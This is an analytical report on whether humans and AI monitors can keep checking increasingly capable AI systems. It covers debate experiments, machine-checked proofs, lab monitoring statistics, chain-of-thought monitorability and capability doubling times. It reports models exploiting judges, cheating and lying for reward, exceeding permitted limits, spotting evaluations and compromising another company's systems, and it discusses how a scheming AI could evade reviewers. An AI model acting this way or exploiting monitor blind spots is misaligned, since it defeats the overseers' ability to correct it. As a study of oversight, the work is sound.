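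In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 non-experts to choose between two claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and went from 51% to 49% among those who questioned a single AI adviser, which was assigned the false claim half the time.

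Individual judges were right 58% of the time, only a little better than a coin toss. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65%. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right three quarters of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. A company could act on those, but it would have no reliable judgement on the other 72%.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently. Without planted beliefs, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. When all the judges were copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one, while the reverse was true in panels of different models. This difference supports Dung and Mai's concern about relying on safeguards that share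 the same weaknesses.

Some researchers have started training models through debate. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which debaters became more accurate at maths but also learned to exploit the judge. In another study, Kenton and colleagues found that models trained through debate cheated for reward less than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. This is encouraging, but it concerns how to make better models rather than whether people can check finished work.

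### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs are a major exception to the rule that stronger authors are harder to check. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. No reviewer could follow everything those agents did, but nobody needs to, because a computer can check the proof itself.

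In proof assistants such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel needs no mathematical insight, and its check doesn't depend on how the author found the proof. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) points out that a mistake by the author can make the check fail but can't make a false statement pass. The check therefore works however large the capability gap between author and checker, as long as the kernel is sound.

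However, the kernel shows only that the formal statement is true, not that it matches what people meant. Lean will still accept a file if "odd" is replaced with "prime" in a definition. It also treats the lower limit of an empty set of numbers as 0, which can make a nonexistent quantity appear to exist. Eigner and colleagues describe work by Bastounis and colleagues, who found mismatches in a published Lean version of a Navier–Stokes proof, including an estimate that used *m* + 5 derivatives where the text had *m* + 4. Because Lean checks the whole chain, a difference in an intermediate step can't make the final theorem false, but a difference in the final statement would mean that Lean had confirmed a different theorem.

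Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no program can always tell whether a translation is faithful. People therefore have to read the final statement and all the definitions it depends on. That is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it takes expertise. When AI systems did most of the checking for meaning in a 2026 project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean, many statements turned out to be wrong.

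Much AI mathematics lacks even this protection. According to Eigner and colleagues, OpenAI released 719 AI-generated manuscripts in October 2026, and about 42% of the main results had Lean versions. Reviewers have to check the rest by reading the proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checker called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of them. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions survived. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof. Several clean reviews by similar models may therefore be weak evidence that a proof is correct. As with the logic puzzles, though, people could recognise a flaw once it was pointed out.

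### From software to strategy advice

Software is the next best case, because people can run it. But a test shows only that a program behaves correctly in the situations tested, and a program can pass every test without doing what its users need. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small experiment in which AI reviewers looked for one planted bug in each of five short functions. They caught some bugs every time and others never, depending on whether the code gave any clue to what it was supposed to do. One otherwise well-written function calculated interest rates with the wrong method for its purpose. One model reviewed it five times, and each time it reported some other problem and declared the method correct. A written specification would have exposed the bug, but then somebody has to check that the specification is right and complete.

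Experiments are harder to check, because repeating a badly designed experiment produces the same misleading result. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI research tools, notes that code for an experiment can run without errors but implement the wrong algorithm. It also cites evidence that AI-generated research ideas lose more of their apparent promise than human ideas do once someone carries them out.

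Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every reviewer missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. This is a good result for AI review, but Litvak didn't count false alarms, and errors planted by a person may be easier to find than those of a strong AI.

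Strategy advice is especially hard to check. If an AI advises a company to release a model now or to wait a year, the company can't try both, and may not learn which was right until it is too late. None of these experiments tests such advice directly. The closest are the debates judged by Carro's participants, but those were about questions with known answers. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, so feeling convinced by advice is poor evidence that it is good.

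| Kind of work | What a check can establish | What people still have to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement is true | Whether it says what they meant |
| Ordinary written proof | Reviewers have found no error | Each step, though a flaw is easy to confirm once found |
| Software | It passes its tests or meets a written specification | Whether the tests and specification cover what matters |
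| Experiment | The analysis runs and others can repeat it | Whether it measures the right thing and leaves nothing out |
| Strategy advice | Some of the facts it relies on | Nearly everything else |

Alignment research falls into several of the table's categories. Training code belongs with software, and tests of today's models belong with experiments, but the claim that a training method will still work on a superintelligence is close to strategy advice. As the capability gap widens, people could therefore lose the ability to judge an AI's arguments about which research to trust while still being able to rely on its proofs and much of its software.

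These experiments also don't test whether people can check large volumes of work, because participants had minutes for each answer and at most a few dozen answers to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no literature on how to extend human oversight to the quantities of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate deception

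In most of these experiments, the AI was trying to be right and sometimes failed, whereas a scheming AI could choose its mistakes. If reviewers find 93 of 100 errors, they will probably catch an honest author's next one, but an author who knows which kinds of errors they miss could make only those and never be caught. Average catch rates are therefore weak evidence of how well reviewers would protect against an opponent that can predict what they will overlook.

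The methods that worked best for people may also fail against deception. Many of the successful participants in Recchia and colleagues' study caught GPT-3.5 contradicting itself, and the researchers warn that a competent deceiver would avoid doing so. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic was a copy of the model whose work it reviewed, so if that model had been scheming, the critic might have helped it.

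In Carro's debates and the sabotage experiment, models argued for falsehoods or hid flaws only when told to, and for one task at a time. Such instructions may not produce a model's most convincing work. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. An AI that has honestly reached a wrong conclusion could therefore be harder to resist than one assigned to defend it, so these tests are a weak guide to slop too. It is less clear how well they represent a scheming AI, which would have its own reasons to be convincing and perhaps months to learn how its reviewers think.

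Machine-checked proofs resist deception much better, because the kernel applies the same rules whatever the author intends. A deceptive author would have its best opportunity when claims are translated from ordinary language, because it could prove something slightly different from what people asked for. Eigner and colleagues recommend fixing the list of claims before any checking begins, so that nobody can quietly swap a claim for an easier one. Mathematicians can do this for a theorem about fluids, but nobody yet knows how to state alignment as a theorem.

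## How much human checking is left inside AI companies

Staff at AI companies have far more work to check than the people in those experiments did, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, now do much of the research that goes into new models. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who direct UK AISI, warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI could improve faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The British government published the letter on 30 November. They see "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

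Two figures from the letter, as reported by Inc. Russia (2026), show how fast agents are taking over research work. Claude models did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher directs nearly six eight-hour days of agent work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

### What the two figures measure

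Anthropic rates its research tasks on a scale from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, the AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, as Mint explains in *AI's role in building AI surging*, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3, and 26% had reached level 4. None had reached level 5.

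Anthropic based these ratings on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken it over. The 26% is therefore Claude's estimate of its own share of the work. It also doesn't measure how closely people supervised, since reading every line and glancing at the result would both count as supervision.

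OpenAI's agents run for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). An agent workday is eight hours of running time, which doesn't show how much work gets done because an agent may do more or less in an hour than a person would. By mid-October, over two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16.

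### How much one person could read

At 5.7 workdays, a researcher's agents run for 45.6 hours a day. The share of their output that the researcher could read is:

share read = (reading speed × reading time) / (agents' writing speed × agents' running time)

Suppose the researcher reads 240 words a minute, a normal speed for ordinary prose. OpenAI hasn't said how much text its agents write, so the table tries three averages:

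| Words written per second of running time | Words per day | Share read in 2 hours | Share read in 8 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 164,000 | 18% | 70% |
| 5 | 821,000 | 3.5% | 14% |
| 25 | 4.1 million | 0.7% | 2.8% |

The writing speeds are guesses, but the change since January doesn't depend on them. Running time has grown more than elevenfold, so if agents write as fast as before, the share of their output one person can read has fallen to less than a tenth of what it was. In the middle row, two hours of reading would have covered 40% of the output at the start of the year.

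Checking is also harder than reading. Someone who checks code at a quarter of normal reading speed would get through less than 1% in two hours. Nobody needs to read everything an agent writes on the way to a result, and a finished program may be short enough to read in full. But a researcher who reads only the finished work has to trust the agent's account of how it got there. OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks complete can contain serious mistakes, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

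OpenAI is still far from Shlegeris's scenario for 2028, which has 100 copies of a model for each member of staff. If those copies ran day and night, they would do 300 agent workdays per person per day, about 50 times OpenAI's October figure. Agent time at OpenAI has been doubling roughly every two and a half months, and at that pace it would reach 300 around the start of 2028. But the median researcher's agents already cost about $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices, and 50 times as much agent time would cost over $120,000 a day. A shortage of money or chips might slow the growth well before then.

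Anthropic may be closer to the 100,000 copies that Shlegeris imagined. In August it had about 30,000 agents at work at any moment on its most-used internal platform.

### Where people still step in

Agents still fail often enough that researchers have to look at what they produce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before OpenAI's September report required at least one human intervention, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*.

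People also still do most of the thinking about what to try. iXBT reports that OpenAI's staff told the company the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mainly from humans, though one researcher credited an agent with suggesting important ones. Another thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 29% of the time at building the environments in which models train and take tests, and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. To improve accuracy, human checkers' catch rate would need to be nearly four times their false-alarm rate where the AI is right 79% of the time, but only a third of it where the AI is right 25% of the time. In Recchia and colleagues' study, people's catch rate was about twice their false-alarm rate.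 A company that cared only about getting right answers would therefore drop human checks on the monitoring of training runs long before it dropped them on that code, even though monitoring a training run is itself a form of oversight.

Speed creates a similar temptation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. Human review of that code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, which describes this as a case of Amdahl's law. The law concerns a process in which only some steps get faster:

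overall speed-up = 1 / (share of time in slow steps + share in fast steps / their speed-up)

If review used to take 20% of an engineer's time and AI makes everything else ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Even if everything else became instant, the speed-up could not exceed five. Engineers can produce eight times as much code in the same working hours only if review used to take less than an eighth of their time or if people now spend less time reviewing each line. Any further increase in output leaves even less time to review each line.

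The working time OpenAI's researchers spend on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. But by mid-August the company's agents were already running for 3.1 workdays per human workday, roughly six times the level at the start of the year, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

### Checking by other AI systems

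De Zoete and Burnikell expect that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to give the checking to other AI systems. Mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models, which may in turn do both the research and the checking. Johnston's model includes the same feedback loop.

At Anthropic, automated systems already do most of the checking of AI agents. One monitor examines every action before it takes effect. In August it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, of which people see about 50.

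So people look at one flagged transcript in 2,000. The system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts. Through this system, a person sees about one transcript in every one or two million. Researchers also look at their own agents' work, so the figure understates human checking at Anthropic as a whole. But researchers are usually looking for a good result, while the people reviewing these 50 cases are looking for misbehaviour.

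Fifty well-chosen cases can be far more useful than fifty random ones, if the automatic systems choose well. The low number of blocked actions doesn't show whether they do. If all 21,000 blocked actions were harmful and the monitor catches 90% of such actions, it missed about 2,300. If it catches 10%, it missed about 190,000. Anthropic would need to measure the catch rate, for example by planting harmful actions and counting how many get through.

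Unlike human review, automatic checking can grow with the work, though it takes extra computing power. OpenAI's monitoring can use about 20% as much computing power as the agents it checks, according to Irtafax. A company can buy that much for as long as it can afford the agents, but it can't hire and train reviewers nearly as fast.

De Zoete and Burnikell say they don't know when AI development will speed up, or by how much. A shortage of computing power or new training data could slow it, and so could AI's difficulty in making sense of ambiguous results, which would also keep people involved. Much of their evidence consists of developers' own estimates, and it reaches them late because companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them. But their concern about checking needs less evidence than a forecast of runaway progress, because it depends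 only on AI output continuing to grow faster than the number of qualified reviewers, as it has this year.

### Reasoning that people cannot read

A reviewer who opens one of the 50 transcripts usually relies on the agent's written reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the newest models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down. Wang and colleagues, in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If so, companies may struggle to keep making their models more capable without also making them harder to monitor.

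Without an agent's written reasoning, a reviewer can see what it did but has to infer why from the surrounding work. A deleted test might be a tidy-up, a mistake or sabotage, and the code may look the same in all three cases. Working out the purpose takes longer than reading it, so the same staff review fewer cases. After an incident, investigators would also struggle to judge whether the fault was likely to recur.

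The share of text that people can read would also become a misleading measure of human checking. An agent that reasons silently writes fewer words per hour, so a researcher could read a larger share of its output while understanding less of its work.

### Which models still count as trusted

Greenblatt and Shlegeris trusted GPT-4 because it was too weak to scheme. That reason still applies, since GPT-4 is no stronger than it was in 2024, but the model it would have to check might now be as capable as Astra. UK AISI says the typical practice is instead for one frontier agent to monitor another, which makes the monitor an untrusted model too.

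Greenblatt called current AI systems "pretty misaligned" in April 2026. That doesn't necessarily mean he thinks they are scheming, since a model can behave badly without a hidden long-term plan. Paul Christiano, who with several colleagues invented one of the main methods for training chatbots and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, described such behaviour in lectures that November. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalising cheating sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks no fix is reliable yet.

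A monitor that mainly optimizes for a high score may write reviews that look thorough but miss what matters. A company can catch this by planting faults for the monitor to find, so it is a lesser problem than a scheming monitor, which could pass every such test and then let a real attack through. Models like those Christiano describes might therefore still be useful as monitors if companies test them often and pay attention to the results. They are not trusted models in the 2024 sense, because the case for using them would rest on how they behave rather than on what they are unable to do.

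Agents can also do serious harm without scheming. In July, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano thinks the incident unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over. This suggests that a company also needs to watch models it doesn't suspect of scheming.

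### What the risk reports rely on

A company can argue that its model is safe because the model is unable to cause a disaster, because it behaves well, or because monitoring would stop it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on the first argument to conclude that the risk of AI automating research was very low. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's models had outgrown most of the company's tests of autonomous work. The conclusion therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

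Sixteen people who work with a model every day can know a lot about it. But even if Anthropic had chosen them at random and all 16 had given the same answer, about one in six of their colleagues might still have disagreed.

Six months later, Claude was doing most of the work in about a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks. In November, METR published a review of the company's August risk report and said the report understated how much AI progress had accelerated. A few days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed.

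It is still possible to argue that AI systems are safe because they lack certain abilities. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, according to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But that is a much weaker claim than that AI can't replace a junior researcher, and it provides less protection, because an AI could sabotage research without being able to lead it.

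Anthropic's evidence that its models behave well has improved in some respects. Help Net Security reported in November that the company rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. In a deliberately weakened test environment, the model went beyond its permitted limits in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But it said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. When UK AISI tested a version before release, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, so those tests provide little evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

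That leaves developers relying more on monitoring, just as monitoring is becoming harder. The arguments also aren't independent, which is what Dung and Mai worried about. Developers use readable reasoning to find out what a model can do, to understand why it behaved well in a test, and to catch it misbehaving at work. If that reasoning becomes less informative, all three arguments weaken together.

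### What companies can show about themselves

Company figures are good evidence that AI labour is increasing. OpenAI and Anthropic used different methods and both found a steep rise during 2026. They also published unfavourable facts, such as the agents' high failure rates. The figures are much less useful for comparing companies, because 26% of tasks and 5.7 workdays are different measures and the industry has no standard method. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges this, along with the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

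Measured success rates can also rise without any change in the models, if researchers learn which tasks agents are good at and stop giving them the others. OpenAI warns that its figures may partly reflect this. It also says that more code and more experiments don't necessarily mean more scientific progress, as The Free Press Journal noted in *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

Outside reviewers can correct some of this. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. But METR says, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions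 about risk. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

The companies' figures cover what agents do and what monitors flag, but not how many hours people spend reviewing agents' work or what share of serious faults those people find. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to its own employees'. With that access, the evaluators could plant faults in the agents' work and count how many reach a human reviewer and how many of those the reviewer notices.

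## How fast the capability gap is widening

The faster AI systems improve, the less time companies have to improve their checks. Researchers most often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and by how many months that length takes to double.

### Time horizons

An AI's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a given reliability. Length means how long the task would take a human expert, so a time horizon measures difficulty and not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the evaluator arrives at its figures. METR pays specialists to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, gives the same tasks to an AI, and fits a curve to the AI's successes and failures:

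chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / 50% time horizon)^*s*)

Here *s* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *s* is 1, an AI with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks, 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, and 99% of the time on tasks of about seven minutes. High reliability matters for control because if a company would catch a scheming AI at its first mistake, the AI can't rely on a plan that works half the time. METR doesn't publish 99% time horizons, which would require many more very short tasks, but it expects them to grow about as fast as other time horizons.

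*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of the results. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete tasks that take a programmer four minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. Greenblatt and Shlegeris considered GPT-4 too weak to scheme. In the 35 months after its release, the best time horizon grew 180-fold, doubling about every 4.7 months.

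The 12-hour figure is very rough because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few tasks that could show the limit of its ability. METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The average doubling time since GPT-4 would be 5.6 months at 5 hours and 3.5 months at 66 hours.

### The latest doubling times

The AI Security Institute applies the same method to hacking. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The newer estimate covers models since late 2024 and uses 80% reliability. Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. To compare models fairly, it limits how much text each one can process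 per task, which understates what the newest models can do. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than the trend predicted.

AISI uses METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks at 80% reliability, or 4.0 months if Mythos Preview is included. METR (2026) gets different figures at 50% reliability, depending on where the trend starts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the safety research firm Lyptus Research worked with ten security professionals to make a separate estimate for hacking.

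| Tasks and reliability | Models included | Doubling time in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software, 50% | Since 2019 | 6.5 |
| Software, 50% | Since 2023 | 4.3 |
| Software, 50% | Since 2024 | 2.9 |
| Software, 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 |
| Hacking (the institute), 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 |
| Hacking (Lyptus), 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 |
| Hacking (Lyptus), 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 |

Progress has been faster since 2024 in both fields, but the exact rate depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimated doubling time for models since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the new set that would take a person at least eight hours.

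These figures describe models released up to the spring of 2026. The strongest models have since become too capable for the tests to measure well. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the institute's longest hacking task takes 12 hours. More recent evidence is harder to turn into a rate. The institute spent five months building what it considered its hardest test, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no human defenders. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours, the first time the institute used the test. The institute sees no evidence that progress in hacking is about to slow.

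### A doubled pace at Anthropic

To find out whether progress had sped up, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Anthropic keeps its own version, which includes unreleased models. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

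METR also drew on interviews, staff surveys and data about training. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices of method gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

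METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, offers another explanation. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same a year later. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may just have benefited later from the same technique. METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than using AI in research probably played a large role in late 2025.

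Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this explanation some support. Progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on the fourth, which allows a model five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic may stay at its faster pace without accelerating further, but if METR is right, each better model could make the next arrive sooner.

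### Pretraining loss

A second sign of acceleration comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving major open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models gave the correct next piece of text a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

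OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to that range would take roughly five or six months at the new rate, but about three years at the old one.

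Loss misses everything that models gain from reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that AI is becoming capable seven times as fast, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored only 137. OpenAI's models were improving quickly in years when the loss figures suggest they had almost stalled, so those figures make the change in 2026 look more dramatic than it was.

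The fall in loss may also be temporary. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation. But he says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models, and thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining could conceivably begin as soon as 2027.

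### From doublings to months

A doubling time gives the length of the control window once someone specifies how wide the window is:

length of window = doubling time × number of doublings

Suppose the window covers a 16-fold rise in time horizon, or four doublings. The table also shows windows half as wide and one and a half times as wide, counted in doublings:

| Doubling time | 4-fold rise | 16-fold rise | 64-fold rise |
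| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 months | 16 months | 32 months | 48 months |
| 4.7 months | 9 months | 19 months | 28 months |
| 4.2 months | 8 months | 17 months | 25 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 2.1 months | 4 months | 8 months | 13 months |

The last two rows divide the 4.2-month doubling time by METR's speed-ups. The 1.4-fold speed-up for all developers gives 3 months, and the twofold speed-up for Anthropic gives 2.1 months. These results may overstate the change, because the 4.2-month figure already includes some models from the faster period. They also depend on the assumption that the doubling time halves when index scores rise twice as fast.

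In Greenblatt and Shlegeris's example, control has to last 15 months, with three for setup and 12 for the company to do 30 years' worth of research. If control works until AI capability has grown 16-fold, it would last 32 months with capability doubling every 8 months, but only about 17 months with capability doubling every 4.2. If capability doubled every 2.1 months, control would fail after about eight months, and the company would have done only 13 or 14 years' worth of research. With everything set up in advance, it would have done 21 years' worth.

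Even this is optimistic. If AI doesn't become transformatively useful until halfway through the window, only the 4-fold column applies, and the project finishes in time only at the 8-month rate.

But the 16-fold figure is an assumption. Nobody has measured either edge of the window in hours of human work, and time horizon does not measure the ability to defeat control. METR's tasks are self-contained, a computer can score them, and nobody tries to stop the AI from completing them. A scheming AI would also need other skills, such as recognising when people are testing it. METR's *Notes* describes November 2026 experiments in which recent models were increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of capability, an improvement that time horizon would not measure.

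Time horizon is also an imperfect guide to usefulness. In another experiment described in the same notes, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic tests. AI might therefore become transformatively useful only at a longer time horizon than its test results suggest, which would leave less of the window for research.

### If AI does the research

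Every row in the table assumes a steady pace, but an accelerating pace would shorten the window further. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software, and the improved software does the next round of research faster. This could happen even with a fixed number of chips.

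Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling software efficiency doubles the speed of research. Each doubling then needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last, but the work goes twice as fast, so:

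length of a doubling / length of the previous one = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.2 months and that time horizon grows in step with software efficiency:

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for four doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 63 months |
| 1 | The same | 17 months |
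| 2 | 29% shorter | 11 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 10 months |

The four-doubling window shrinks less than one might expect, because the first doubling or two still take several months. A very wide window would shrink more. If *r* were 2 and nothing else slowed growth, any number of doublings would fit into about 14 months, so no improvement in safeguards could extend the window to the 15 months in Greenblatt and Shlegeris's example. Physical limits would eventually stop such growth, but perhaps not before AI was far beyond control.

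*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in 2025, describes such a loop, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later developed a forecasting model, and in February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR produced a simpler version with eight parameters. According to METR, Kwa's version predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

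According to Mowshowitz, METR's findings at Anthropic led many people to expect this sooner. He calculates that progress is now several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal figures and concludes that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But such extrapolation assumes that the last parts of research will be as easy to automate as the first.

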